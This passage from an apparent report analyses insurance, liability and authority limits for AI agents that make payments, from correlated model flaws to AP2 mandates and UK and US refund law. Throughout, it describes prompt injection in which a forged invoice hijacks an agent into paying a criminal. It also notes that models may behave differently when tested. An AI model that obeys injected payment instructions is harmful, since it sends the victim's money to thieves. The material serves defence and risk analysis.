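Insurers normally rely on large numbers to make losses predictable, and Xu and colleagues show why that fails here. They let *q* be the probability of a shared shock and compare each agent's expected loss with and without it. As the number of agents grows, the variance of the average loss per agent approaches *q*(1 − *q*) multiplied by the square of that difference, and adding more agents can't reduce it below that level. In the example above, the expected loss is £1 per agent whether the agents are independent or share a flaw. The standard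 deviation of the average loss is about 3p for a million independent agents, but about £32 for any number of agents with the shared flaw.

Real agents are somewhere between these extremes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single adversarial prompt could trigger every agent built on the same model at once. Having one agent check another's work, a common safeguard, would also be less effective if both run on the same model. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80 percent of deployments. If the three split that 80 percent equally, a flaw in one provider's models could reach about 267,000 of the million agents.

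There are reasons to expect smaller failures than that. Each provider offers several types of model with different weaknesses, and Trout and colleagues note that developers often fix flaws quickly. So far, attacks that could spread across many agents have appeared only in research demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss. Most developers also keep a second provider on standby, which helps during an outage but wouldn't stop a theft that nobody had noticed.

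Using models from several companies may help less than it seems to. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weaker models from the same company. It is unclear whether this also happens outside these markets. Evidence from prompt injection tests is mixed, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacks carried over to other companies' models much better than the attacks in APort Vault did.

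Criminals are another reason the average loss may not stay the same. If finding a flaw costs $100,000 and each vulnerable agent yields $100, the attack pays only when more than 1,000 agents share the flaw. If a million agents share it, the same work could bring in $100 million. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a widely shared model becomes an attractive target because the potential take grows with the number of agents, while the cost of the attack may not. The probability of a shared failure would then rise as more people adopted the model. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, but this part of the argument relies only on the basic economics of theft.

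### Why a test result can't be used as *p*

Published success rates can be correct without measuring the chance that the invoice business loses money when it receives a malicious invoice. Two such rates give very different results in the formula. In APort Vault, money reached a forbidden recipient in 0.18 percent of runs without the authorization check, which would make the business's expected loss about £7. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's adaptive test, attackers got an unauthorized email sent in 96.7 percent of scenarios, which would make the expected loss almost £3,900.

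That chance depends on several steps. Suppose half of the forged invoices get past the email filter, the model accepts 10 percent of those, and 40 percent of the resulting payments get past the bank's name check and the owner. Multiplying these three rates gives the 2 percent in the example. A test of the model measures only the middle step. If the business used the test result of 10 percent as *p*, it would overestimate its expected loss fivefold. The test result would equal *p* only if the other steps stopped nothing.

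The attackers in a test also differ from the ones a business will face. Criminals study a target's defenses and look for a way around them, so past attacks don't set an upper limit on the success of future ones. Nagaraj and Lee contrast this with bank lending, where the economic conditions that cause borrowers to default aren't designed to get around the bank's defenses. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

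A rate that is accurate for one business may be wrong for another. Xu and colleagues simulated customers who used agents for different work and compared ways of estimating their losses. Estimates based only on which product the customer used were off by an average of $17,700 per task. Adding the customer, the task and a record of the agent's actions cut the average error to $569. The researchers set the losses by their own rules, so real estimates would probably improve by less. Rates would still differ between businesses, because the same model can do far more damage with access to a company's payment system than with access to a folder of drafts.

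Trout and colleagues nevertheless recommend that insurers use tests until they have enough claims. Insurers would estimate how often a system fails from ordinary performance tests, and how bad a failure could be by deliberately attacking it. This is reasonable if they treat the results as rough. Tests are most useful for comparing two versions of the same system under the same attacks, and for setting a range. The invoice business could calculate its expected loss with *p* at 0.2, 2 and 20 percent, giving £8, £80 and £800, and ask whether it would accept the highest figure.

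### Published forecasts

Several research firms have forecast how much harm agents will cause, but most of their forecasts would be hard to judge. The best known is from Gartner, a technology research company, which first predicted that abuse of AI agents would account for 25 percent of enterprise breaches by 2028 (Intelligent CXO, *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI*, 2024). In June 2026 Gartner (2026) kept the number and the year but changed the event, predicting that 25 percent of breaches will come through "agent-based attack surfaces" because of weak machine identities and missing policy controls.

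The two versions could have different outcomes. If a thief copied an agent's credential from a server and never contacted the agent, the breach might count under the new wording but not the old. Judging either version would require knowing what caused a representative sample of breaches, including those that companies keep private. Even if the forecast were correct, we would learn little about losses, since a quarter of all breaches could account for 1 percent of the money lost or most of it.

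In another forecast, published in April, Gartner (2026) predicts that 25 percent of companies' generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from a 2025 baseline of 9 percent. But few companies publish their minor incidents, and an application could have five of them without the company losing any money. A third Gartner forecast, described in DBTA's *Predicts 2026*, is that through 2027 abuse of task-driven agents will cost four times as much as abuse of systems with several agents, but no public source records either cost.

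IDC (2025), another research company, predicted that by 2030 "up to 20%" of the 1,000 largest companies will have faced lawsuits, substantial fines and dismissals of chief information officers because of poorly controlled agents. Taken literally, "up to 20%" would be correct even if no company faced any of these. It is also unclear whether a company must face all three to count. The CIO.com article *Who will be the first CIO fired for AI agent havoc?* (2026) treats any one of them as enough, which would be much more common.

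Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecasts that a company's use of AI agents will cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals in 2026. This is easier to check, because one clear case would confirm it. With less than four weeks of the year left, no such case seems to be public, though a company could easily dismiss someone without announcing why. State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* tracks a similarly clear prediction, that an attack using deepfakes or agents would trigger an emergency NATO or UN debate. That had not happened when State of AI last reported on it, and the prediction concerns diplomacy more than money.

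The prediction market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* counts only incidents that are a direct consequence of an AI system's decisions, actions or output and would not have happened without it. One copy of the market gave a 25 percent chance of such an incident by the end of 2026 and 71 percent by the end of 2030. An earlier copy gave 34 percent for 2026 and the same 71 percent for 2030, so traders had lowered only their 2026 estimate.

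The theft from Binance in October shows why such rules matter. The $6.3 billion loss was far above the threshold, but the theft probably could have happened without the company's AI tool, and if so, it shouldn't count. A forecaster with looser rules could count it as a successful forecast.

In 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether, before 2025, people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster in a G20 country that cost more than $1 billion. The community put the chance at 1 percent, and it didn't happen. This is weak evidence of skill, because a forecast of 10 percent would have looked nearly as good. Judging forecasts of rare events takes at least hundreds of similar questions, because only about three in 300 events with a 1 percent chance each should happen.

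The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* predicted that cybercrime losses by 2031 would be about 52 percent higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. Nobody will be able to check this difference directly, because only one of the two scenarios can happen. The difference is also modest compared with recent growth in losses reported by the FBI, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. That is about 27 percent a year, a rate at which losses would grow by 52 percent in less than two years. These figures cover all cyber-enabled crime, most of which doesn't involve a victim's AI agent.

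Forecasts of how much money agents will handle also vary. Morgan Stanley estimates that agents will make $190 billion to $385 billion of US online purchases in 2030, while the consultancy Bain estimates $300 billion to $500 billion, according to American Banker. If attacks and errors cost 0.1 percent of that spending, the yearly loss would be between $190 million and $500 million. But the 0.1 percent is an assumption, and the spending estimates may include many purchases that a person approves.

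### The data that would be needed

To estimate how losses grow with authority, researchers would need records from businesses that give their agents different limits, including businesses with no losses. Each record should include the limit, the number of payments, the amount lost and the amount recovered. It should also include failed attacks, because two losses could come from four attacks (a 50 percent success rate) or from 1,000 (0.2 percent), and these call for different responses.

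A few thousand businesses could provide enough data. If the invoice example were accurate, each business would suffer 0.08 successful attacks a year, so 1,250 similar businesses would suffer about 100 a year. If attacks were independent, 100 would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent. Comparing three different limits would take about 3,750 businesses, 1,250 for each limit.

Comparing losses across businesses could mislead, because those that give their agents high spending limits may also have better security. Their losses might be low even if higher limits made each of them less safe. A payment company could avoid this problem by first raising limits for a randomly chosen group of customers, then comparing their losses with those of the rest. It would have to keep the increases small enough that a customer who was hacked could bear the loss.

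Little of this information is public. Trout and colleagues say that public incident databases rarely, if ever, give exact costs, and Xu and colleagues note that there is no history of settled insurance claims for AI agents yet. Insurers could pool their private claims data, and model providers could supply usage data. Pricing risk from few losses has some precedent. Trout and colleagues point out that by the 1970s insurers were pricing the risk of nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy despite having very little data, and credit this partly to engineers who inspected the plants.

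Researchers could learn little about shared failures even from good records of ordinary losses. They would also need to know how many agents depend on each model, cloud service and payment tool, which Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks. An insurer with that information could work out how many agents one flaw would affect and how much money those agents could spend, even without knowing how likely the flaw was.

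## Which limits on an agent's authority reduce the loss?

For a business that mostly pays the same suppliers, a list of approved bank accounts probably prevents the most loss while blocking the least legitimate work. Spending caps and small balances do little against a single forged invoice, but they limit how much a hijacked agent can take before anyone notices. Human approval works best for the few unusual payments. Software outside the model must enforce all of these limits.

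### Inside an authorization check

Suppose the invoice agent reads the forged bill for £940 and requests the payment. The authorization check receives the account number, the amount and the reference, but not the email. It compares them with its rules and its own records, such as the total paid so far that day. If the payment passes, the check sets aside £940 of the day's allowance and issues a credential for that payment only. The software that connects to the bank then verifies that the credential matches the payment and sends the payment. If the payment fails the check, the bank never receives the request.

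Gong and colleagues include two requirements that a developer could easily miss. The approval must cover the exact payment details, because otherwise the agent could get approval for one account and then submit a payment to another. The check must also refuse the payment or refer it to a person if it can't reach its records.

One test compared three designs on 36 scripted attacks, including amounts over the limit, changed recipients and attempts to use one approval twice. The first design gave the agent direct access to the payment system and let all 36 through. The second ran its checks in the same software as the agent and didn't tie each approval to one exact payment, and it let 20 through. The third used an independent check and let none through. All three designs accepted all eight legitimate payments.

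The test used no language model, so it shows that the rules worked as written but doesn't measure how often a real attacker would succeed. It also included only eight legitimate payments, too few to estimate how much ordinary business such a check would block.

An authorization check can confirm that a £940 payment is under the limit and that the account belongs to an approved supplier, but not that the payment is wise. The request doesn't show whether the boxes arrived, whether anyone ordered them or whether another firm sells them for £600. The owner could require every invoice to match a purchase order and a delivery note, as many accounts departments already do. This would stop a bill for boxes nobody ordered, but it would also delay a real bill whenever somebody filed the delivery note late. It also wouldn't show whether the business needed so many boxes.

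### Low balances and spending caps

Caps and low balances reduce *V*, the amount one successful attack can reach. Suppose the invoice business has £60,000 in its main account and its only rule is the £1,000 limit per payment. A hijacked agent could empty the account in 60 payments. If the agent instead had its own account with £5,000 and no overdraft, it could lose at most £5,000, even if every software rule failed. Automatic top-ups would undo most of this protection, because the bank would refill the account as the thief emptied it.

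A daily cap also limits the loss and doesn't require a second account, but a thief can steal up to the cap each day until somebody notices. A lower cap also delays more genuine payments. The table shows this trade-off if every invoice is for £400 and invoices arrive at random, averaging eight per working day.

| Daily cap | Invoices covered | Working days a year when some invoices wait |
|---|---|---|
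| £4,000 | 10 | 46 |
| £4,800 | 12 | 16 |
| £6,400 | 16 | 1 |

Raising the cap from £4,000 to £6,400 would let a thief take £2,400 more in a day, but it would remove nearly all the delays. Many owners would probably accept the larger possible loss for fewer delays.

A budget limit can also leave a supplier unpaid without warning. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)*, a guide for developers who use the company's payment service, warns that an agent may schedule a payment that exceeds its budget and find out only on the due date, when the system refuses it. To prevent this, Dakota lets the agent check how much of its budget is left after subtracting the payments it has already scheduled.

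Separate caps for each recipient can add up to more than the owner intended. If the business has 40 approved suppliers and a cap of £1,000 a week for each, the agent can pay out £40,000 a week. Each new supplier adds another £1,000, even if the owner raises no cap. Dakota therefore requires a ceiling on the total before a customer can add a recipient. It counts replacing a recipient as adding one, because the new recipient starts with an unused budget.

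Neither a £5,000 balance nor a daily cap changes the expected loss of £80 a year from single forged invoices, because each forged invoice is for £1,000 or less. Lowering the limit per payment to £500 would halve the loss to £40. But if a tenth of the invoices are for more than £500, the owner would have to handle 200 a year, which at 33p each would cost about £67 in time, more than the £40 saved. The lower limit would be worthwhile only if the agent were easier to fool. For example, if it accepted 20 percent of forged invoices instead of 2 percent, the lower limit would save £400 a year.

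### Approved recipients

An allowlist reduces *p*, the chance that a malicious invoice succeeds. If the criminal's account isn't on the list, the payment fails no matter how convincing the invoice is. In the example, where every forged invoice asks for payment to a new account, the list would prevent nearly all of the £80 expected loss.

The list would also stop about 20 genuine invoices a year from suppliers with new bank details. If the owner spends ten minutes confirming each by phone, that costs about £67 a year. The list would barely pay for itself if 2 percent of forged invoices succeeded, but at 20 percent it would save £800 at the same cost. Since nobody knows the real success rate well, this is a good reason to prefer the list.

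The list of approved suppliers should contain account numbers, because anyone can put a supplier's name on an invoice. The agent should also be unable to edit the list. Even then, the agent could pay an approved supplier for goods nobody ordered. That money may be easier to recover, since the business knows who has it.

Allowlists are more limiting when an agent is shopping, because people often want it to find a shop they don't already know. Approving a large online marketplace may also admit every seller on it, including dishonest ones.

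### Single-use credentials, delays and revocation

A single-use credential, like OpenAI's payment tokens, limits the loss if the credential itself is stolen. In the test by Gong and colleagues, the independent check rejected all four attempts to reuse an approval and all eight attempts to change the recipient or payment method. But single-use credentials don't protect a business whose agent has been fooled, because the system issues a new one for each payment that passes the check.

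These limits block very little legitimate work. However, if the connection drops just after the bank has paid a supplier, an agent that requests another credential and tries again may pay twice. Its software should therefore check what happened to the first payment before retrying.

A delay gives someone time to stop a false payment, which also reduces *p*. The delay has to come before the bank sends the money, because a Faster Payments transfer can't be cancelled afterwards. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cutoff at Plaid, where customers can cancel a transfer only until Plaid submits it to the payment network.

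Many suppliers allow 30 days for payment, so the invoice business could hold every payment for a day with almost no disruption. An agent buying concert tickets couldn't wait that long. A delay only helps if someone looks at the waiting payments, so the owner would need a daily list with any unusual ones at the top.

Revoking an agent's authority prevents further payments but doesn't recover earlier ones. It usually happens after somebody has noticed a problem, and it can take effect too late. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of the City University of New York, which paid one bill twice because someone cashed the original check before the university placed a stop on it. The university never recovered the $544.

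Revoking too much authority can block legitimate payments. In the software Zheng and colleagues tested, one signed permission covered both the correct payments and the outdated ones, so revoking it would have stopped them all. Separate permissions for each task would reduce this problem. Early expiry dates also help, because they end the agent's authority even if nobody notices an attack.

### Limiting changes instead of amounts

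A cap on amounts can be a poor limit when the danger is that money goes to the wrong recipient. In Zheng and colleagues' example, from November 2026, a company's agent has to make payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Before leaving the agent to work alone, the company approves the usual recipient and one alternative for each payment, and allows at most one payment to go to its alternative. This permits five plans, since either every payment goes to its usual recipient or one of the four goes to its alternative. The company later chooses a plan, but the payments are due before the payment service can verify which one it chose.

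Suppose the correct plan sends the 12 units to the alternative recipient and leaves the other payments alone. An attacker has taken over the agent, which holds valid signatures for all eight possible payments. Any of the eight would pass a check of its recipient, amount and signature.

The payment service could cap the total that goes to alternative recipients. The cap has to be at least 12 units, because the company has approved sending the 12-unit payment to an alternative recipient. But three payments of 4 units also add up to 12. The attacker can misdirect all 24 units by sending the 12-unit payment to its usual recipient and the three smaller payments to their alternatives.

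The service could instead allow only one payment to an alternative recipient. The attacker can still send the 12 units to the usual recipient and one payment of 4 to its alternative. The other two payments can go only to their correct recipients, so the attacker can misdirect at most 16 units.

| Limit on payments to alternatives | Worst set of wrong payments | Units at risk |
|---|---|---|
| At most 12 units in total | 12 + 4 + 4 + 4 | 24 |
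| At most one payment | 12 + 4 | 16 |

No rule can reduce the 16-unit loss until the service can verify which plan the company chose. Suppose the company had instead chosen to redirect only the first payment of 4 units. The service would have to accept 12 units to the usual recipient, 4 to an alternative recipient, and the other two payments to their usual recipients. An attacker can submit the same four payments when the company's plan is to redirect the 12. The signatures, amounts and account balance are identical, so any rule that accepts the company's payments also accepts the attacker's. The attacker's payments send the 12 and one of the 4s to the wrong recipients, for a total loss of 16 units.

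The service could do better by requiring a message, signed by the company, that identifies the plan. Any payment that could wait for the message would then put no money at risk. If the message were optional, a hijacked agent could leave it out.

Zheng and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If up to *q* payments may change recipient, and *q* is no more than half the number of payments, the amount at risk can't fall below the sum of the 2*q* largest payments. In the example, *q* is 1 and the two largest payments are 12 and 4.

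The reduction in the example, from 24 to 16, is a third, the largest possible with four payments and one change. Zheng and colleagues also tested batches of 16 to 64 payments in which a quarter could change recipient. Limiting the number of changes reduced the total at risk by 16 to 17 percent with amounts from simulated bank transactions and by 10 to 13 percent with amounts from a catalog of test payments. When they kept the catalog's original payment sequences and allowed one change in each, the reduction was only 2.69 percent. If all the payments in a batch are the same size, the two limits work equally well.

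The researchers tried larger batches and more changes after earlier results showed small gains, so the 2.69 percent deserves as much attention as the higher figures. Three of the four researchers are affiliated with FluxA, a payments company. That affiliation matters little for the proof, which anyone can verify. A business could apply the limit with an ordinary counter.

The figures measure how much money could go to the wrong recipient, not how much a thief would keep. The company has approved all eight possible recipients, so an outside attacker would profit only by controlling or working with one of them. The invoice business could still use the idea by allowing only one supplier account change a week. If its 20 genuine changes a year came at random times, the limit would delay a genuine change in about three weeks of the year.

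### When human approval helps

With a £1,000 limit, approving every payment would take more of the owner's time than it saved, as the earlier calculation showed. The owner would also be looking for about four false invoices among 2,000, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. False invoices in the example are even rarer, at one in 500.

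People may also start to ignore warnings that appear too often. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often reasonable, but a clinician who dismisses dozens of useless alerts may also dismiss an important one. Neither study involved payments, and owners may check more carefully when their own money is at stake. Still, both suggest that agents should ask for approval less often.

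An allowlist can limit the owner's review to invoices with new bank details. There would be about 24 of these a year, made up of 20 genuine invoices and the four forgeries. One in six would then be forged instead of one in 500, and the owner would have time to call each supplier. *Provable Authority* proposes human approval for similar exceptions: a new recipient, a changed destination, an unusually large amount or a payment method that can't be reversed.

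The approval also has to apply to the payment the owner saw. *Provable Authority* proposes doing this with a hash, a short code that software calculates from the recipient, amount and other details. If the agent changes the account number after the owner approves, the code no longer matches and the payment fails. The paper comes from ChainIT, which sells such a system, and describes a design rather than test results.

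A matching code doesn't prove that the owner understood the payment. Gong and colleagues make the same point about blockchain records, which can show that someone approved a payment but not that they understood it. Showing information from the business's records on the approval screen, instead of the agent's explanation, would help. An owner who sees "new account, first used today" has more reason to call the supplier than one who reads a hijacked agent's assurance that everything is in order.

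Tests in 2026 found that requirements for human approval of higher spending caps did not always hold.

### How a purchase works under AP2

Google's AP2, a standard for purchases by agents, combines several of these limits. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection and treats every language model as a possible attacker, so ordinary software has to do all the verification, even at a company that also uses a model.

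Each purchase needs a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent is buying, and a payment mandate, which covers the amount, the recipient and the card. A "closed" mandate is for one exact purchase, while an "open" mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent will choose later.

If the user is present, AP2's *Flow Examples* gives this sequence:

1. The agent fills a basket at a shop. The shop signs a record of the items and the price.

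2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app on the user's phone. No language model may run this screen.

3. The user reads the details and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The app then signs both mandates with the user's key. Both include a hash of the shop's record, so nobody can use them for a different basket.

4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the user's card details. That company verifies it, sometimes together with the card network, and issues a payment token for this purchase.

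5. The agent gives the shop the token and the checkout mandate. The shop compares the mandate with the current basket, and its payment processor verifies that the payment belongs to the same purchase.

6. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts.

In one version of this process, the agent's provider signs with its own key after the user approves. The shop then has to trust that the provider showed the details correctly and got the user's consent.

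To let the agent shop alone, the user first signs two open mandates on the trusted surface. These contain the user's conditions and identify the agent's key, so a thief who copies the mandates can't use them without that key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, the shop signs the basket as before. The agent then signs two closed mandates with its key and sends them with the open ones.

The company that holds the card details checks the payment against the user's payment conditions, and the shop checks the basket against the conditions on what the agent may buy. If either company can't tell whether a purchase meets the conditions, it can ask for the user to approve the purchase directly.

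The conditions include most of the limits discussed above. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists an amount range, a total budget, permitted recipients and a limit on repeat payments. It also lists the earliest and latest dates for a payment, which could let a user impose a delay. A checkout mandate can also list acceptable products. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent may buy one pair of socks and one pair of shoes, either red or blue, so a basket with both pairs of shoes would fail.

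A list this exact would have excluded the poor £95 pair of shoes in the earlier example, but the user would have had to do much of the shopping first. The user would also need to read the list before signing it, because the agent drafts it and may have read a doctored product page. A looser condition, such as any pair under £100, saves the user this work but allows a bad choice. AP2 accepts this trade-off, and its security guide relies on the conditions to limit the loss if the agent chooses badly.

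An agent could also use one open mandate for several purchases by presenting it to more than one shop. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids presenting it again until a receipt shows that the earlier purchase was rejected. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having ordinary code verify each mandate before the agent's key signs it, but an attacker who controlled the key could bypass that code. Card companies and payment processors could still refuse the extra purchases, which AP2 permits but doesn't require.

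Revocation has a similar weakness, because AP2 leaves the management of active mandates mainly to the agent's software, which the attacker may control. It would be safer if the user could cancel a mandate directly with the company that issues the payment tokens. AP2 does recommend that mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and one of its sample mandates lasts an hour.

### Visa, Mastercard and the FIDO Alliance

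Unlike AP2, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is designed to identify which agent is contacting a shop. The agent signs its web requests, and the shop verifies the signature. This can help the shop reject impostors, which reduces the number of malicious orders it receives.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2 because it concerns what the user authorized. Mastercard developed it with Google and made it compatible with AP2, so the two are not really competitors. A shop could use Visa's protocol to identify an agent and then use a mandate to check what that agent may buy.

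| Standard | What it establishes | Fraud it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | What the user approved, and whether the purchase fits | A poor purchase that meets the conditions |
| Verifiable Intent | What the user authorized | A poor purchase that the user's instructions allow |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Which agent is making the request | A genuine agent acting on false information |

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is trying to turn this work into common standards. In April 2026, it announced that it would start from contributions by Google and Mastercard (FIDO Alliance, 2026). One working group, led by members from Amazon, Google and Okta, covers how agents prove their identity and authority. Another, chaired by members from Visa and Mastercard, covers payments. According to *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the payments group will evaluate and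 further develop the contributions, so the final rules may differ from today's AP2.

Banks also need to see what the user approved. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), shops, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information. EMVCo, which maintains the standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework that would give them access to it. If a bank could see that a customer had authorized one pair of shoes for up to £100, it could refuse a £900 laptop even if the agent presented a genuine card token. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports a separate effort to make the companies' systems work together.

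A common standard would reduce losses only if shops and banks insisted on it. The Universal Commerce Protocol is a shopping standard that works with AP2. Its *AP2 Mandates* requires a shop to refuse any order without a checkout mandate once the shop and the agent's platform have both agreed to use AP2. A hijacked agent then can't leave the mandate out, but it could go to a shop that doesn't use AP2 and pay with a stored card, if it has access to one.

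For now, few buyers can rely on these protections. In July 2026, Lumar, a company that assesses websites' readiness for agents, classed AP2 as in early pilots and knew of no verified live use by an outside company. According to its documentation, AP2's initial version is for payments such as credit and debit cards, with real-time bank transfers planned for later. The invoice business pays by bank transfer, so it would have to set its limits through its own payment software or its bank.

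## Who pays when an agent's payment goes wrong, and can the loss be insured?

If a criminal tricks the small business's agent into paying a forged invoice for £940, the business will probably bear the loss in the US and the EU. In the UK, the business could seek a refund in two ways, but a bank could plausibly reject both. The agent's maker will usually owe little, because its contract limits its liability. Insurance may help, but many policies cover only frauds that deceive a person.

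### The forged invoice under UK law

Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, UK banks generally have to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day after they learn of it. A payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with the bank.

The bank would argue that the owner consented to a series of payments by letting the agent pay any invoice up to £1,000. The owner could reply that this consent covered bills from real suppliers, not payments to a stranger who had hidden instructions in an email. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the UK security think tank RUSI on December 2, 2026, considers a nearly identical case. It concludes that the rules don't make clear what a customer consents to by setting up an agent.

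The owner's argument would be stronger if the bank had agreed to the agent's limits. The regulations allow a customer and a bank to agree on spending limits and on a form of consent, which could presumably include a list of approved accounts. A payment to any other account would be much easier to call unauthorized. A rule that exists only in the agent's instructions is weaker evidence because the bank never accepted it.

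The bank also has to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. A record that someone used the right credential isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. But customers must take reasonable steps to protect their credentials, and a customer who fails to through gross negligence bears the whole loss. A bank might argue that an owner was grossly negligent in giving the agent the password to the firm's online account.

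The owner would be better off if the agent paid through a payment initiation provider, a regulated company that starts bank transfers for customers. The provider must not change the amount or recipient the customer specified. The bank refunds the customer for an unauthorized payment first, and can then recover the money from the provider if the provider was responsible. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says these providers would remain responsible for what their AI systems do.

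The second route is the refund scheme for APP fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 20* (2024) requires banks to refund victims who paid through Faster Payments on or after October 7, 2024. The scheme covers individuals, small charities, and businesses with fewer than ten employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of up to €2 million. The invoice business could well qualify. The law firm Freshfields (2026) explains that the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, up to a cap of £85,000, so each would pay £470 of a £940 refund.

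But the scheme defines an APP scam as one that deceives "a consumer" into transferring money. The business owner never saw the invoice, so the bank could argue that the criminal deceived only software. The owner could reply that the definition of a consumer includes small businesses, and a company can only be deceived through whoever acts for it. If a clerk had fallen for the invoice, the company would still count as the victim. It isn't clear, though, that the same applies when the invoice deceives an agent.

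A bank could argue that the business consented to the payment and wasn't deceived into making it. The owner would have a better claim if the criminal had stolen the password or deceived the owner directly.

| What happened | Refund as an unauthorized payment? | Refund as APP fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copied the agent's credential and used it | Probably | No |
| A forged invoice fooled the owner | No | Probably |
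| A forged invoice fooled the agent | Unclear | Unclear |
| The agent paid a real invoice twice | Probably not | No, because there was no fraud |

The Payment Systems Regulator's *PSR APP Scams engagement Session 7* (2024) gives the first row some support. It classes payments made with intercepted or manipulated authentication codes as unauthorized. An owner might argue that hidden text manipulates an agent in a similar way, but the agent's credential and the bank's security would both have worked as intended.

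The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between banks and their smaller customers, decides cases by what is fair and reasonable, so it might treat the owner more favourably than the rules alone would. The rules may also change. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation* (2026), a consultation published in July, asks whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability need updating for agents. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK payment firms, said in March that it would consider the same issue.

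### The same payment in the United States

In the US, Regulation E protects individuals who make electronic transfers from personal accounts. A household whose agent paid a forged bill could try to use it, but the invoice business couldn't.

The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, part of Regulation E, treats a transfer as unauthorized if another person started it without actual authority and the customer gained nothing from it. The definition makes an exception for transfers by someone to whom the customer gave a card or other means of access. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds their authority. The customer is "fully liable" for those transfers until telling the bank that the person may no longer make them.

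Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from a US law firm, applies this rule to AI agents and calls the question of whether the customer or the bank bears the loss largely settled. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, treats the question as open, especially when someone has compromised the agent. Goodwin is probably right about an agent that simply makes a mistake, since that case closely resembles the one of the careless co-worker.

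Liability is harder to settle when an attacker hijacks the agent. The customer gave access to the agent, not the attacker, and Regulation E's commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized if someone obtained the means of access through fraud. But an attacker who hijacks the agent by hiding text in a bill may never obtain the card or password. Regulation E also defines a person as an individual or an organization, which excludes software. If the agent is only a tool, someone has to decide whether the customer or the attacker started the transfer. Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, found no guidance on AI agents from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, as of November.

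How much the customer loses could depend on whether the transfer counts as authorized. The Consumer Bankers Association explains that a customer's liability for an unauthorized transfer is at most $50 if they report it within two days of discovering it, and at most $500 if they report it later but within 60 days. If the transfer counts as authorized, the customer could bear the whole loss, even if it emptied the account. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that the CFPB should update Regulation E, because people may not want to use agents without dispute rights.

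Most company transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted. It is harsher on customers than the rules for consumer transfers. A company is responsible for any payment order it authorized, directly or through an agent in the legal sense. It can also be responsible for an unauthorized order if it agreed to a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed that procedure in good faith.

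The company can still escape liability by proving that the order came neither from someone it had trusted with payments nor from someone who got in through its own systems. A company with a hijacked agent would struggle to prove this, because the false order came through its own software. The supplier's name on the order might not help either, because under Article 4A the bank that receives the money can rely on the account number alone unless it knows the name and number belong to different people.

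Article 4A does protect a company by requiring its bank to comply with any written agreement or instruction that restricts which payment orders the bank may accept. If the invoice business had an agreement limiting payments to its approved suppliers, and the bank paid a stranger anyway, the business would have a much stronger claim.

### Card disputes

Card customers have more ways to get their money back. Under US credit card rules, a customer owes at most $50 for unauthorized use. That limit doesn't apply if the person who used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But customers can still dispute a purchase if they didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed.

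If an agent pays a fake shop £150 for a handbag that never arrives, the customer can dispute the payment for non-delivery, whether or not the agent had authority to buy the bag. The customer has a weaker case if a doctored listing leads the agent to buy poor-quality shoes that match their description.

The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the card networks' own rules go further than US law, freeing customers from all liability for unauthorized payments and providing procedures for undelivered goods. The shop or one of the banks involved usually bears the loss instead. According to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, American Express became the first card network to introduce purchase protection specifically for agents in April 2026. New payment systems built on cryptocurrency may have no such protections, so an agent that chooses the cheapest way to pay could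 leave its user without the right to a refund.

Under UK law, a customer owes nothing for an unauthorized card payment in most online purchases unless they acted fraudulently. Carelessness with the card wouldn't defeat their claim, but they would still need to show that letting an agent shop didn't amount to consent.

### European payment and product law

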